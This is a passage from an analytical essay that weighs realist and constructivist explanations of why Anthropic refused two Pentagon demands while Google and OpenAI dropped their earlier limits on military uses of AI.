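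Some of Anthropic's outside supporters had interests of their own. Trade groups for technology companies and government contractors told the courts that their members feared similar treatment. Retired military officers and Catholic theologians had less obvious commercial reasons to support the company.

This reading explains why Anthropic might refuse to sign, but it explains less well why the company would risk so much. Popularity with app users does not obviously make up for losing the federal government and every company that sells to the military, and Anthropic could not have counted on that popularity or on a quick injunction. A realist has to assume either that Anthropic thought the threats were empty or that it valued its reputation at many billions of dollars. Both are possible, but the only evidence that it valued its reputation that highly is the refusal itself.

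Fear of entrapment fits the refusal better. Anthropic wanted the alliance, and had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Even after the break, it offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon could replace it. It objected only to being drawn into particular uses. A realist can accept this explanation if the company was worried about blame and lawsuits, but if Amodei would have objected to the surveillance even when nobody could trace it to Claude, he was acting on a norm.

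### A constructivist reading of the limits that fell

Constructivists would look for changes in who held the norm at Google and OpenAI. Google's pledge was partly a concession to employees, who forced it on reluctant managers. Alphabet had about 99,000 employees at the end of 2018 and 183,000 at the end of 2024, so at least 46% of the 2024 workforce arrived after the pledge. The workers also had less power by then. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed around fifty people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

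A realist can explain those facts equally well. If managers kept the pledge because they feared resignations, it became less valuable to Google once that fear passed. Staff turnover supports the constructivist account only if the managers themselves had come to believe in the pledge. There is little sign that they had, and Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it made the pledge and when it dropped it.

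Hassabis is harder for both schools to explain. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he reportedly insisted that the company's technology would not go to the military. In 2025 he put his name to the post that replaced the weapons pledge. Either he changed his mind, or he still disliked military work and thought commercial and political pressure left him little choice.

Most of OpenAI's old board left in November 2023, after firing Altman and failing to keep him out. Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed its ban on military use. No public evidence links the departed directors to the ban, but the two events may be connected, because those directors had worried more than Altman about whether the company was cautious enough.

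A rival norm may also have displaced the old one. After Russia invaded Ukraine, and as competition with China grew, more people in the technology industry came to believe they had a duty to help democratic governments defend themselves. Manyika and Hassabis appealed to this duty, but a company that wanted defence contracts for the money would use the same language.

The same norm of defending democracies has sometimes cost Anthropic money. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If his figure is right, Anthropic believes in the norm enough to lose revenue over it, yet it still refused two of the Pentagon's demands. A company can therefore support national defence without dropping its limits. Google and OpenAI could have adopted the new norm and kept more of their old rules.

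### Three cases, unequal pressures

The government openly threatened Anthropic, but no official is known to have threatened OpenAI in 2024 or Google in 2025. Both gave up their limits anyway, perhaps because their norms were weak or because defence contracts were very attractive. An ultimatum can also make a company more stubborn, since giving in publicly is humiliating. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its limits if the Pentagon had privately offered it more money instead.

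The limits also differed in how demanding they were. Google renounced all AI weapons and OpenAI all military uses, while Anthropic defended two narrow exceptions after conceding nearly everything else. If we count those concessions, all three companies relaxed their rules on military work. A narrow limit is also easier to keep, at least until a customer decides to punish a company for it as a warning to others.

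The companies also influenced one another's decisions. OpenAI's change made military work more ordinary, and Google followed thirteen months later, more slowly than the interest account predicts. Anthropic's punishment then changed the choices of everyone else. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. If other developers now sign "any lawful use" contracts, they may have no objection to the terms, or they may be afraid of being punished too.

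Even Anthropic's conduct that winter is hard to explain by business interest or principle alone, because it refused the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. The company may have cared more about surveillance and weapons than about a pause, or thought a unilateral pause would achieve less.

The limit on autonomous weapons should eventually provide a better test of Anthropic's sincerity. Amodei said that the models were not reliable enough, and they are improving quickly. If Anthropic's own evaluations show that a model is reliable enough and the Pentagon accepts proper oversight, the stated reason for refusing will no longer apply. If Anthropic meant what it said, it would then negotiate, even if its customers and staff still liked the refusal.
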